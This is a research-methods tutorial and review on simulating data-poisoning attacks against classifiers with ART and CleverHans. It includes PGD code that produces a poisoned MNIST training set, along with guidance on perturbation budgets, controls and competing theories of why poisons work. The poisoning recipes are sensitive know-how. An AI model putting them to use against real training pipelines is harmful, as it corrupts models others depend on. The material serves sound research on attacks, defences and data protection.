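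|---|---|
| A backdoor in a classifier | Backdoor Poisoning, Clean Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger Backdoor, Adversarial Embedding, Sleeper Agent |
| A wrong answer on chosen inputs | Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope, Gradient Matching |
| Lower accuracy in general | Poisoning SVM |
| A backdoor in an image generator or similar model | Backdoor DGM ReD, Backdoor DGM Trail |

Only one of the eleven attacks in ART's poisoning module is an availability attack, and it works only on support vector machines. The module has no ready-made attack for lowering a neural network's general accuracy, which makes it tempting to borrow FGSM or PGD from the evasion module. There is less reason to do so for a backdoor or targeted attack, because ART already has attacks built for those purposes.

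A study's code usually shows which module the researchers used. Evasion attacks have a `generate` method that returns perturbed inputs without labels, while most poisoning attacks have a `poison` method that returns examples with their labels. One of these poisoning attacks, the Clean Label Backdoor, also uses an evasion technique. It takes the same parameters as PGD for budget, step size and number of steps, plus a model to compute gradients from, and adds a trigger.

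Older studies had less to choose from. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes only evasion attacks, along with a filter for detecting backdoor poison.

### Splitting the data

The researcher first splits the data into training and test sets, stores the test set in its own file and never passes that file to the attack. If the victim model needs a validation set, it should be split from the training data after poisoning, as in the network-traffic study.

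When adapting a tutorial, it is easy to perturb the test set instead of the training set. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) gives PyTorch users a complete FGSM script that perturbs MNIST test images. The accuracy of its pretrained network falls from 98.73% with no perturbation to 90.59% at ε = 0.1 and 16.54% at ε = 0.3. The unchanged script therefore measures evasion, not poisoning.

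To turn the script into a poison generator, the researcher has to load the training images, save the perturbed ones, and remove the lines that skip images the network already misclassifies. Those lines would otherwise leave these images out of the poisoned set.

The researcher also has to turn off the script's shuffling. Otherwise the perturbed images come out in random order, and pairing them with the labels in their original order will make about nine in ten labels wrong on a ten-class dataset. The victim model will then perform badly because of the wrong labels, but the result will look like the effect of a very strong poison.

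### Training the crafting model

The crafting model is usually an ordinary classifier that the researcher trains on clean data, either the same images the attacker will perturb or a separate set. Its architecture may or may not match the victim's. A matching architecture and shared data make the attack easier, so the write-up should state which architecture and data the crafting model used. If the simulated attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, the researcher can use ART's `EnsembleClassifier` to combine several trained models and compute one perturbation against all of them.

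Many people download a trained model instead of training one, and a weight file can contain malicious code. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a critical flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1, whose Kubeflow component loads PyTorch weight files without restricting their contents. The tutorial script loads its weights with PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting, which blocks anything other than weights, and it is sensible to do the same with a downloaded crafting model.

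Researchers who write their own FGSM code also have to switch the crafting model to evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, which randomly turns off parts of a network during training, stays active and makes the gradients noisy.

### Wrapping the model and setting ε

ART's attacks access the model through a wrapper that provides the same prediction and gradient functions to every attack. The meaning of ε depends on two of the wrapper's settings. `clip_values` holds the minimum and maximum allowed data values, and `preprocessing` holds a number to subtract from every input and a number to then divide the result by.

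Most image classifiers expect normalised inputs, meaning that each pixel has had the dataset's mean subtracted and has then been divided by the standard deviation. A step of ε on normalised data changes the pixel itself by

change on the 0 to 1 scale = ε × standard deviation

so the same number gives very different perturbations on different scales:

| Scale of the data when the attack adds ε = 0.1 | Change in brightness levels, out of 255 |
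|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25.5 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.1 |
| Normalised MNIST (standard deviation 0.3081) | 7.9 |
| Normalised CIFAR-10 (standard deviation about 0.25) | 6.4 |

A researcher who wants 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but adds it to normalised images gets about 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget, and may conclude that the attack is harmless. The opposite error can make the perturbation larger than intended. If a paper reports ε = 0.1 without stating the scale, the change could be 25 levels, which is easy to see, or 6, which is hard to see.

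Clipping on the wrong scale does more damage. Normalised MNIST pixels run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white. If the attack clips them to between 0 and 1, every white pixel loses 1.82 normalised units, or 56% of the full brightness range. This leaves the images grey and washed out, and changes them far more than the perturbation does.

The remedy in ART is to pass images on the 0 to 1 scale, set `clip_values` to (0, 1) and put the mean and standard deviation in `preprocessing`. ART then normalises the images internally and applies ε to the pixels. If the model has its own normalisation layer, `preprocessing` should stay at its default of (0, 1), meaning a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the images aren't normalised twice.

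CleverHans users must prepare the data themselves. Inkawhich's tutorial script does this by hand. It converts each normalised image back to the 0 to 1 scale, adds the signed step, clips, and normalises again before passing the result to the network. The script takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, which is safe because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of a gradient.

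ART's default settings are a poor guide to choosing a perturbation budget. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page, FGSM and PGD both default to an ε of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, and PGD's default step size is 0.1. If a researcher lowers ε to 8/255 but leaves the step size unchanged, each step is more than three times as large as the budget. Every step then moves each feature to an edge of its permitted range, so PGD can't make the small corrections that distinguish it from FGSM. A step size of 2/255 is a reasonable choice for that budget.

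The `minimal` option in `FastGradientMethod` searches for the smallest step that makes the crafting model misclassify an image. It should stay off, as it is by default. With it on, images close to the decision boundary would get weaker perturbations than the rest, and the stated ε would no longer be the perturbation size for every image.

### Generating the perturbations with the right labels

FGSM raises the loss on a label that the researcher can specify. If the researcher passes no labels to `generate`, both ART and CleverHans v2.1.0 use the crafting model's own predictions.

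When the crafting model misclassifies an example, this default sends the perturbation in the wrong direction. If the model classifies a picture of a frog as a cat, the attack raises the loss on "cat" and may push the picture back towards "frog". With only two classes, such as harmless and malicious traffic, raising the loss on the wrong class always lowers it on the right one, so every signed step is the reverse of the intended one.

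The number of affected examples depends on whether the crafting model was trained on the images being perturbed. If it has learned those images almost perfectly, it will predict nearly all their labels correctly, and the default will do little harm. But if the model has never seen the images and is 90% accurate on them, the default will misdirect the perturbation on one image in ten.

ART's default is meant to prevent label leaking. An FGSM perturbation made with the true label depends on that label, so a model in adversarial training can learn to infer the label from the perturbation and seem more robust than it is. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* advises against passing true labels in untargeted attacks. The advice is sound for evaluating robustness but doesn't suit a poisoning simulation, because a poisoner knows the training labels and is happy for the victim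 to learn from the perturbation instead of the picture. The researcher should therefore pass the true labels and record having done so.

Turning on ART's `targeted` setting also makes the attack treat the labels as the outputs the attacker wants. Passing true labels then produces images that are easier for the crafting model to classify than the originals. CleverHans makes this mistake less likely by having separate arguments, `y` and `y_target`, and rejecting calls that set both.

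The code below makes a poisoned MNIST training set with PGD in ART. The array `chosen` holds the indices of the images the attacker perturbs.

```python
crafter = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=crafting_model, loss=loss_fn,
    input_shape=(1, 28, 28), nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0), preprocessing=(0.1307, 0.3081))

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    crafter, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255, max_iter=20)

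x_poison = x_train.copy()
x_poison[chosen] = attack.generate(x=x_train[chosen], y=y_train[chosen])
np.savez("poisoned_train.npz", x=x_poison, y=y_train)
```

### Clipping, checking and saving the set

ART clips the perturbed images to `clip_values`, which keeps pixel values in the valid range but removes part of the perturbation. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, and clipping cancels any downward step on them. The average change can therefore be well below ε even when FGSM moves every pixel it can, so both numbers are worth reporting.

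Three checks at this point catch most of the scaling and label errors. No pixel should differ from its original by more than ε, and a run with ε set to 0 should return the original images exactly. The crafting model should be less accurate on the perturbed training images than on the originals, though this confirms only that the attack ran. If its accuracy has risen, the labels or the `targeted` setting are probably wrong.

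The saved file should pair each perturbed image with its original label, as in the last line of the code. Storing the crafting model's new prediction instead would combine perturbation with label flipping, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

The file format can also weaken or erase the perturbation. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and the CleverHans technical report warns that some perturbations are too small to survive this rounding. A budget of 8/255 is safe, since FGSM then moves each value by exactly eight levels. JPEG is a bad choice at any budget because it discards fine detail, and ART includes JPEG compression among its defences for this reason. PNG files and numerical arrays avoid this loss.

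The researcher makes this file once and never changes it. But many training scripts modify images as they load them, and a programmer may add the perturbation in that step, which recomputes it every epoch. If the script uses the gradients of the model being trained, the experiment becomes adversarial training. If it uses a fixed crafting model with a random starting point, the victim model trains on different poison every epoch, which few real attackers could arrange.

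Both libraries include adversarial training tools, which are easy to use by mistake but don't belong in this procedure. ART has an adversarial trainer among its defences. The training function in CleverHans v2.1.0 accepts an adversarial example as an argument and then averages the loss on clean and perturbed inputs.

### Training and scoring the victim

The researcher trains the victim model from new random weights on the saved file, with the same settings as for clean data. The researcher applies ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, during this training and not before the attack.

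ART makes it easy to reuse the crafting model as the victim, because the wrapper that the attack needs also has a `fit` method. Calling `crafter.fit(x_poison, y_train)` on a neural network continues training from its current weights, which were already trained on clean data and are the weights the perturbations target. The result therefore describes one round of further training by a victim whose exact model the attacker has. Some real systems do update an old model this way, so this is a legitimate case to study, but the figures don't apply to a model trained from scratch.

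The researcher measures the victim model's accuracy on the test file set aside at the start, prepared exactly as it was for the baseline model. Both models need several training runs with different random seeds, because the initial weights alone can change the accuracy.

### Three comparisons

A drop in clean accuracy shows that the poisoned set is worse than the original, but the gradient may not be the cause. Training a separate victim model on each of several further training sets, with the same settings, helps to identify the cause.

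The first training set contains the unperturbed data and serves as the baseline. It should go through the same code as the poisoned data, including clipping and saving, with ε set to 0. Any loss of accuracy from file formats or scaling then also appears in the baseline and is not attributed to poisoning.

Another control replaces each gradient-sign perturbation with random noise of the same size. If the noise harms the victim model as much, the attack's choice of direction adds nothing. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε is too small for this comparison. Its root mean square is only 0.58ε, whereas FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, so it would make FGSM look better than it is. A simple fix is to flip the sign of each entry in the attack's perturbation at random and clip again. This also works for PGD, whose changes are often smaller than ε.

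The last comparison is with a victim trained only on the examples the attacker did not perturb. Suppose an attacker perturbs 10,000 of 50,000 images. A victim trained on all 50,000 clean images scores 94%, and one trained on the 40,000 untouched images scores 93%. If the poisoned victim also scores 93%, the poison has done no more harm than deleting the 10,000 images would have. If it scores 85%, the perturbed images are misleading it. If it scores 93.5%, they are still of some use as training data.

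The model trained on the full set and the one trained only on the clean images should receive about the same number of updates. With batches of 128, one epoch takes 391 updates for 50,000 images and 313 for 40,000, so 200 epochs on the full set correspond to about 250 on the smaller one. If the attacker perturbs every image, there are no clean images to train on, and the natural reference is chance accuracy, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

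### Why tables of numbers need more care

A slightly altered row in a table may describe something that cannot exist, a problem that slightly altered images don't have. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out that perturbation methods from image research ignore the structure of tabular data, and that published evaluations often count the resulting invalid records as real attacks.

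An invented record of network traffic describes four packets, 2,400 bytes in total, sent over TCP. The dataset also has a column for average packet size, here 600 bytes. Preprocessing scales each numeric column to run from 0 to 1 and splits the protocol into three columns, with a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 for the others. The table shows one FGSM step with ε = 0.05, converted back to the original units.

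| Column | Range | Original | After FGSM and clipping | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 0 to 1,000 | 4 | 54 | 54 |
| Total bytes | 0 to 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Average packet size | 0 to 1,500 | 600 | 675 | 675 |
| TCP, UDP, ICMP | 0 or 1 each | 1, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 |

No network could produce the perturbed record, which describes 54 packets that contain no bytes, have an average size of 675 bytes and travel mostly by TCP but slightly by two other protocols. A step of 5% of each column's range is large for most traffic records because they are tiny compared with the largest one in the dataset. Here it raised the packet count from four to 54.

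The last column applies the repair rules from AURORA, Silva and colleagues' tool for testing models on tabular data. AURORA rounds values that must be whole numbers, and within each group of category columns it sets the highest value to 1 and the others to 0. The protocol is valid again, but the packets, bytes and average size are still inconsistent with one another because the rules treat each column or group separately.

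Repair can also undo the attack. If ε is below 0.5, the original category keeps the highest value, so the repair removes the perturbation from the category columns. Whole numbers also return to their original values when the step is less than half a unit. At ε = 0.05, for example, a count of failed logins that ranges from 0 to 5 moves by only 0.25 and rounds back. The researcher should measure the perturbation after the repair, since the poisoned set may be almost identical to the original.

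In ART, `mask` marks the features that the attack must leave unchanged, and ε can be a list with a separate limit for each feature. A researcher could freeze the protocol columns and the average packet size, set sensible limits for packets and bytes in their own units, and then recalculate the average from the new values. Any record that still breaks a rule has to be removed. AURORA gives less weight to implausible records when it scores a model, but a victim model would train on them at full weight.

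Invalid records can make either the attack or the defense look more effective than it is. Many data pipelines reject a row with a protocol value of 0.95, so the poison might never reach a real victim. In an experiment without such checks, a poison detector could score perfectly by flagging fractions in columns that should hold 0 or 1, but it would fail against an attacker who submits valid records.

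The choice of crafting model is also narrower. Tree-based classifiers are common for tabular data, and Silva and colleagues used one, CatBoost, in their test on network intrusions. ART can wrap CatBoost, but `FastGradientMethod` needs gradients of the model's loss with respect to the input, and decision trees do not have useful ones. To simulate poisoning of a tree-based victim, the researcher has to compute the perturbations on a different kind of model, such as a neural network or logistic regression, and then train the trees on the saved perturbed data.

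## What a network learns from perturbed training data

Every image in the saved file still matches its label, so a victim model could in principle learn normally despite the perturbations. In the main test of whether it does, Fowl and colleagues found that PGD perturbations too faint to notice can leave an image classifier less accurate than random guessing. Researchers agree on the effect but still dispute the explanation, which affects how to interpret a simulation's results.

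### The main experiment

Fowl and colleagues trained a crafting model on clean CIFAR-10 images, froze its weights, and used its gradients to perturb every training image within a budget of 8/255. They left the labels unchanged. They then trained victim models from scratch on the perturbed images and scored them on clean test images. The table gives the scores for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network often used in this research.

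| What the victim trained on | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 94.56% |
| Images with random noise | 90.52% |
| Images perturbed with FGSM | 76.35% |
| Images perturbed with 50 steps of PGD | 16.53% |
| Images perturbed with 250 steps of PGD | 6.25% |

The 6.25% score is well below the 10% expected from guessing, and on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, chance shifts a guesser's score by only about 0.3 percentage points. So the victim picks up information about the true class but tends to assign it the wrong label.

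FGSM did much less damage than PGD, and its damage depended heavily on the network being trained. GoogLeNet, another image network, had an accuracy of 47.50% after training on FGSM images, nearly 29 points lower than ResNet-18. A researcher who tried only FGSM on a ResNet-18 would report a moderate loss of accuracy, although the same perturbation budget allows an almost total loss. Short PGD attacks can also mislead; *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which 20 steps of PGD failed as poison. Finding no harm in a simulation with one step, or with 20, is therefore weak evidence that the training process is safe.

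For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues used class-targeted perturbations, which push all images of one class towards the same wrong class. For example, the perturbations might push every frog image towards "ship" while the label stays "frog". They worked there too, and the team released the perturbed dataset as ImageNet-P.

Other groups have since reproduced the CIFAR-10 result, though not the exact figure. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, measured 11.21% accuracy after training on Fowl and colleagues' poison, against 94.45% after training on clean data. Liu and colleagues measured 19.11% with the class-targeted version, against 91.45%. Both groups trained a ResNet-18, but for different lengths of time and with different settings. Because replications differ this much, a gap of a few points between two poisons from different papers is weak evidence that one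 is more effective.

Both 2026 papers call such data "unlearnable examples" because they study it as a way to protect data. Someone who posts photographs online could perturb them first, so that a company that collects them without permission trains a useless model. The experiment is the same as for poisoning, except that the person who adds the perturbations is the defender.

The kind of victim matters more than these differences in training. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on similar poison, which they made with a method from their work on the two-level problem.

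| Victim model and dataset | Trained on clean data | Trained on poison |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.41% | 10.42% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.90% | 12.19% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 58.09% | 57.60% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 96.57% | 41.42% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.64% | 34.80% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.03% | 34.87% |

The multi-layer perceptron, a simple network without the convolutions that suit the others to images, lost half a percentage point of accuracy on a dataset that ruined VGG-16's performance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with four other poisons, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by between 2.5 and 7 points and a ResNet-18's by between 70 and 85. The linear classifier's drop was smaller partly because its accuracy was only 39.13% on clean data. Zhu and colleagues add that a small change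 to the input can grow as it passes through many layers. Testing on a small network to save computing time can make a strong poison look harmless.

### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues favour an explanation that builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that help to predict the class but are invisible to people. Researchers had often treated adversarial examples as flukes of a particular model.

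Their definitions are for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

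A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong one. The 100 weak features in the worked classifier example behave this way at ε = 0.2, while the strong feature still points to the correct class. Nothing in ordinary training favors one kind of feature over the other, since both lower the loss.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took each CIFAR-10 image, chose a wrong class, perturbed the image until a trained model assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog, changed slightly so that the model classified it as a cat, would be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

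When the wrong class was chosen at random for each image, the new network reached 63.3% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. When every class had one fixed wrong class, it reached 43.7%. The second result is more surprising because the visible content of the training images was consistently matched with the wrong label, and a network that had learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat would fail on the clean test. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments and also found that the networks learned enough to classify ordinary images.

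Two years before Fowl and colleagues published their tests, Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that this experiment is a poisoning attack with the labels renamed. If the ten classes are numbered 0 to 9, each image of class Y can be perturbed towards class Y + 1, with class 9 going to class 0. When the images are also labelled Y + 1, the network learns to associate each class's faint features with that class, and it does fairly well on clean images. Subtracting 1 from every training label restores the correct labels, and training works exactly as before because the numbers are only names for the classes. But every prediction is now lower by one, so the network tends to classify clean images of class Y as Y − 1.

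For example, suppose an attacker perturbs pictures of planes towards "bird" and leaves the label "plane". A network trained on these pictures learns that faint bird features mean "plane". Clean test pictures of birds contain those features, so the network classifies many of them as planes. It also learns from the visible bird shapes in the pictures labelled "bird", and its accuracy depends on whether the faint features or the visible shapes influence its predictions more.

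### A perturbation that fools the model but makes weak poison

If this account is right, a perturbation that carries no features of another class should do less harm in training, however well it fools the crafting model. Nakkiran made such perturbations with an attack that, at each step, lowers both the crafting model's loss on the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks on the true class. They fool the crafting model, but the ten other networks still give the right answer. Networks that had no part in the attack also resist these perturbations.

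Nakkiran trained networks on ordinary PGD images and on these non-transferring ones. Both sets used ε = 8/255, ten steps and the shifted labels. The table restates the results with the labels shifted back, which turns the experiment into clean-label poisoning.

| | Ordinary PGD | Non-transferring perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting model gives the attacker's chosen class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A new, cleanly trained model gives that class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
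| Victim's clean accuracy | 40.4% | 75.9% |
| Victim gives the wrong class that the theory predicts | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The two attacks fool the crafting model almost equally often, yet one leaves the victim's clean accuracy 35 points higher than the other. This is strong evidence against choosing a poison by its test-time score. It also suggests that ten steps of PGD are enough to fool the crafting model nearly every time, whereas in Fowl and colleagues' results the damage from training still grows between 50 and 250 steps. The settings differ, so the figures don't form a single curve, but a test-time score near 100% can't show whether more steps would make a stronger poison.

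Whether the perturbations push other models towards the same wrong class may be a better guide to how much a network learns from them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their fixed-class images and found that the ones that learned most were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made on a different network. In their reply to Nakkiran, they added a point for the non-transferring perturbations to their plot of these results and reported that it fitted the trend.

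Counting how many other models a perturbation fools isn't enough to predict how well it poisons training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks between ImageNet networks. In one comparison of two networks with the same design, 56% of successful FGSM images also fooled the other network, compared with 46% for an untargeted iterative attack. Yet FGSM is the weakest poison among the attacks in Fowl and colleagues' results. This is likely because Kurakin and colleagues counted any wrong answer, while under the wrong-class account the perturbation must carry the features of one particular class.

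*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* interprets the relabelling experiments differently, as a kind of distillation in which a new model learns to copy an old one from its answers. On that reading, the perturbed images have no special status, since any sufficiently large set of the old model's answers might work. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiments work across different architectures, so the new model can't be copying the old one's weights. If it is copying the features the old model uses, they wrote, then the distillation account restates their own hypothesis. The distinction matters little for poisoning in practice, because the victim learns the wrong association either way.

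### Evidence inside the poisoned victim

Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation on networks trained on the perturbed images. The networks fitted those images almost perfectly, so the poison had not stopped them from learning, but they performed poorly on the clean originals. Ordinary overfitting would not usually cause this failure, because a network that has memorised its training images can usually still recognise them after a change too small for a person to see. The networks had evidently come to depend on the perturbations.

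Fowl and colleagues also found that the victim models' mistakes were the reverse of the crafting model's. For example, if the crafting model classifies perturbed planes as birds, the victim should classify clean birds as planes. A victim that had merely failed to learn would not be expected to make those particular mistakes.

They then relabeled each perturbed image with the class that the crafting model assigned to it, and the images became useful for training again. Relabeling could not have helped if the perturbations had only hidden the images' content. The perturbations contain information that helps classify clean images, but the original labels attach it to the wrong classes.

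Another test used an adversarially trained network to craft the perturbations, and they made weak poison. Such a network relies less on non-robust features, so its gradients carry less information about how to insert them. A simulation that crafts its poison with a robust model will therefore understate the threat.

Any researcher who has trained a victim can repeat some of these checks with very little extra computation. Scoring the victim on the clean originals of its training images takes one pass through the data, as does tabulating which classes it confuses. Relabelling takes one more training run. Together, these checks can show whether low accuracy comes from wrong associations or from a more mundane problem, such as shuffled labels or a scaling error.

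### Shortcuts that carry no features of any class

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, instead propose that the perturbations act as shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as when a network recognises cows by the grass behind them. If the perturbations on frog images resemble one another and differ from those on ship images, a network can learn to recognise the perturbation and pay little attention to the frog. Clean images lack the perturbation, so a network that relies on it classifies them poorly.

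Yu and colleagues separated the perturbations from their images, gave each one its image's label, and trained simple classifiers on them. A linear model fitted 91.5% of the untargeted PGD perturbations and all of the class-targeted ones. The same kind of model fitted only 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations are therefore much easier to sort into classes than the images. Changing the activation function in the crafting model made little difference, so the result does not depend on one network design.

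Shortcuts can also be made from scratch, without a crafting model or any gradients. For each class, one procedure picks a corner of a high-dimensional cube and draws random points around it. It turns every coordinate of a point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, scales the resulting pattern down until it is barely visible, and adds it to a picture of that class. Although the patterns are unrelated to what the pictures show, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached only 13.54% accuracy on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. Making the patterns for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with more than an hour for the PGD perturbations.

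The patches were essential. When Yu and colleagues used a separate random value for each pixel instead, ordinary cropping and flipping during training was enough to keep the victim's accuracy high. A poison has to survive the victim's image processing, and patterns with some local structure survive it better.

This experiment shows that a shortcut alone can ruin a classifier, but not that PGD poison works only as a shortcut. On clean images, a victim that has lost its shortcut should score at about chance with no particular pattern in its errors, whereas one that has learned wrong-class features should make errors in a predictable direction and can score below chance. The score of 6.25%, the matching confusions and the recovery after relabelling all favour wrong-class features. The synthetic patterns left the victim slightly above chance, as expected from a pure shortcut.

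Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen images and checking whether the victim model's prediction matched the perturbation or the image. It matched the perturbation 94% of the time with Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns and 97% with Liu and colleagues' own method. They don't list Fowl and colleagues' attack among the other methods that behave this way. Another gradient-based method, which crafts its perturbations on an adversarially trained model, scored below 18% on the test although it is a strong poison. This suggests that a perturbation can do severe damage even if the model usually doesn't respond to it in the same way when it is added to a different image.

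Zhu and colleagues also doubt that linear shortcuts explain everything. They found that data poisoned with Fowl and colleagues' method was about as hard for a linear model to separate as clean data, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect fits that Yu and colleagues report. The measurements may differ because perturbations are easier to separate on their own than after they are added to images. Zhu and colleagues also argue that if the poison were just a linear shortcut, it should harm a linear model as much as a deep one, but linear models trained on several poisons still scored over 30% on clean images.

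They instead propose an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much one set of numbers reveals about another. They compare a network's internal features for clean images with its features for the perturbed versions. Effective poisons reduced the mutual information between the two, and across ten kinds of perturbation, the size of this reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. However, one poison based on repeating noise patterns reduced mutual information more than Fowl and colleagues' attack did but left the victim with higher accuracy, 17.41% against 11.21%. Low mutual information is probably a symptom rather than the reason poisons work, because a victim that responds to the perturbation will represent clean and perturbed images differently, whether it has learned a shortcut or the features of a wrong class.

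Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that poison makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. They roughly measure linearity by how far a model's accuracy falls under an FGSM attack at test time, since FGSM treats the loss as linear. When half the training data carried class-targeted PGD perturbations, an FGSM attack of 1/255 lowered the victim's accuracy by 25 points more than the comparison model's. All the poisons they tested increased the drop. But both older explanations predict the same result, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns will also be easy to fool with them. The experiment does show that poisoning can leave a model more open to evasion even when its clean accuracy looks acceptable.

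PGD poison seems most likely to work in both ways. Its perturbations are regular enough for a network to learn quickly, and their content belongs largely to other classes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data unlearnable, separates loss-raising perturbations from shortcuts by how they are made, reserving "shortcut" for patterns made without gradients. A loss-raising perturbation can therefore still give the victim a shortcut in Yu and colleagues' sense.

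### When FGSM gives away the label

FGSM can create a shortcut through label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found this while using FGSM for adversarial training on ImageNet. Although the attack is meant to cause errors, the trained network classified between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM-perturbed images correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean images.

A linear classifier shows the extreme case. For logistic regression with weights w and labels +1 and −1, the loss gradient with respect to the input is a negative multiple of y·w, and so

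FGSM perturbation = −ε · y · sign(w)

Every example of class +1 gets the same pattern, and every example of class −1 gets that pattern with its signs flipped. The pattern alone is therefore enough to identify the label. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the input, which makes the pattern less regular, but a trained network can still learn some of it.

When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the true label with the class that the network considered least likely, accuracy on perturbed images dropped to between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean ones. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) later reported label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels, and argued that it can always occur in networks trained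 on one-step perturbations.

Label leaking is probably not the main reason FGSM poison works. If it were, one-step FGSM should be the most harmful attack, since it leaks the most, but it is the least harmful in Fowl and colleagues' experiment. In the worked classifier, the FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.05 reveals the label completely, yet training on the perturbed data lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

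Kurakin and colleagues' setting also differs from poisoning in two ways. Half of each training batch was clean images, so their network had to keep learning from ordinary pictures. Their perturbations also changed at every training step, whereas those in poisoned data stay fixed. These differences may explain why Kurakin and colleagues saw no label leaking with iterative attacks, while Yu and colleagues could easily read labels from 250-step PGD perturbations.

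### What changes when some images are clean

In the main experiment, the victims trained only on perturbed images. Fowl and colleagues also trained victims on mixtures of clean and perturbed data. Accuracy was 93.65% with 80% clean and 20% perturbed data, and 93.90% with the clean 80% alone. The difference of a quarter of a percentage point could easily be chance, and including the perturbed images had about the same effect as leaving them out.

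Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same attack and a wider range of mixtures.

| Share of training images perturbed | Clean images only | Clean and perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.3% |

Even with nine perturbed images for every clean one, the victim reached 85.3% accuracy, slightly higher than when it trained on the clean images alone. Accuracy collapses to 6.25% only when the training set contains almost no clean images.

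Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let g꜀ be the average gradient of the loss on the clean images with respect to the network's weights, gᵤ the average gradient on the perturbed images, α the share of perturbed images and η the learning rate. For a small training step, the loss on the clean images changes by about

−η g꜀ · [ α gᵤ + (1 − α) g꜀ ]

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the change becomes −η(1 − α)‖g꜀‖². The perturbed images then slow learning from the clean ones by taking up part of each step, but they don't push it in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues report measurements that support the assumption that the gradients are perpendicular.

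The wrong-class explanation suggests that perturbed planes and clean birds should produce conflicting gradients, because the victim learns from the planes that faint bird features mean "plane" and from the birds that they mean "bird". The results in the table show little sign of this conflict. Perhaps a large network can fit both sets of images by combining the faint features with the visible shapes, learning that bird features mean "plane" only when they appear on a plane. Neither group tested this directly.

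Clean training images offer a class little protection if they all belong to other classes. Zhu and colleagues applied Fowl and colleagues' attack to every training image of one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine classes alone. The victim network correctly classified 0.2% of clean test images from the poisoned class and 95.3% of those from the other classes. Only a tenth of the dataset was perturbed, but that left the victim with no clean examples of the poisoned class. This result fits the shortcut explanation better than the wrong-class one, since the victim seems to have learned to identify the class by the perturbation and to reject images without it. Overall accuracy would still be about 86%, so the average would hide the severe damage to one class.

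### Defences and pretrained victims

Fowl and colleagues also trained victim models with common defences, and the two groups that retested their poison in 2026 reported newer figures, both using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy of the same procedure when the training data is clean. This is the fair comparison because most defences lower accuracy even without poison.

| Defence during the victim's training | Source | With poison | With clean data |
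|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Liu and colleagues | 35.90% | 83.93% |
| Random cropping and flipping | Liu and colleagues | 19.11% | 91.45% |
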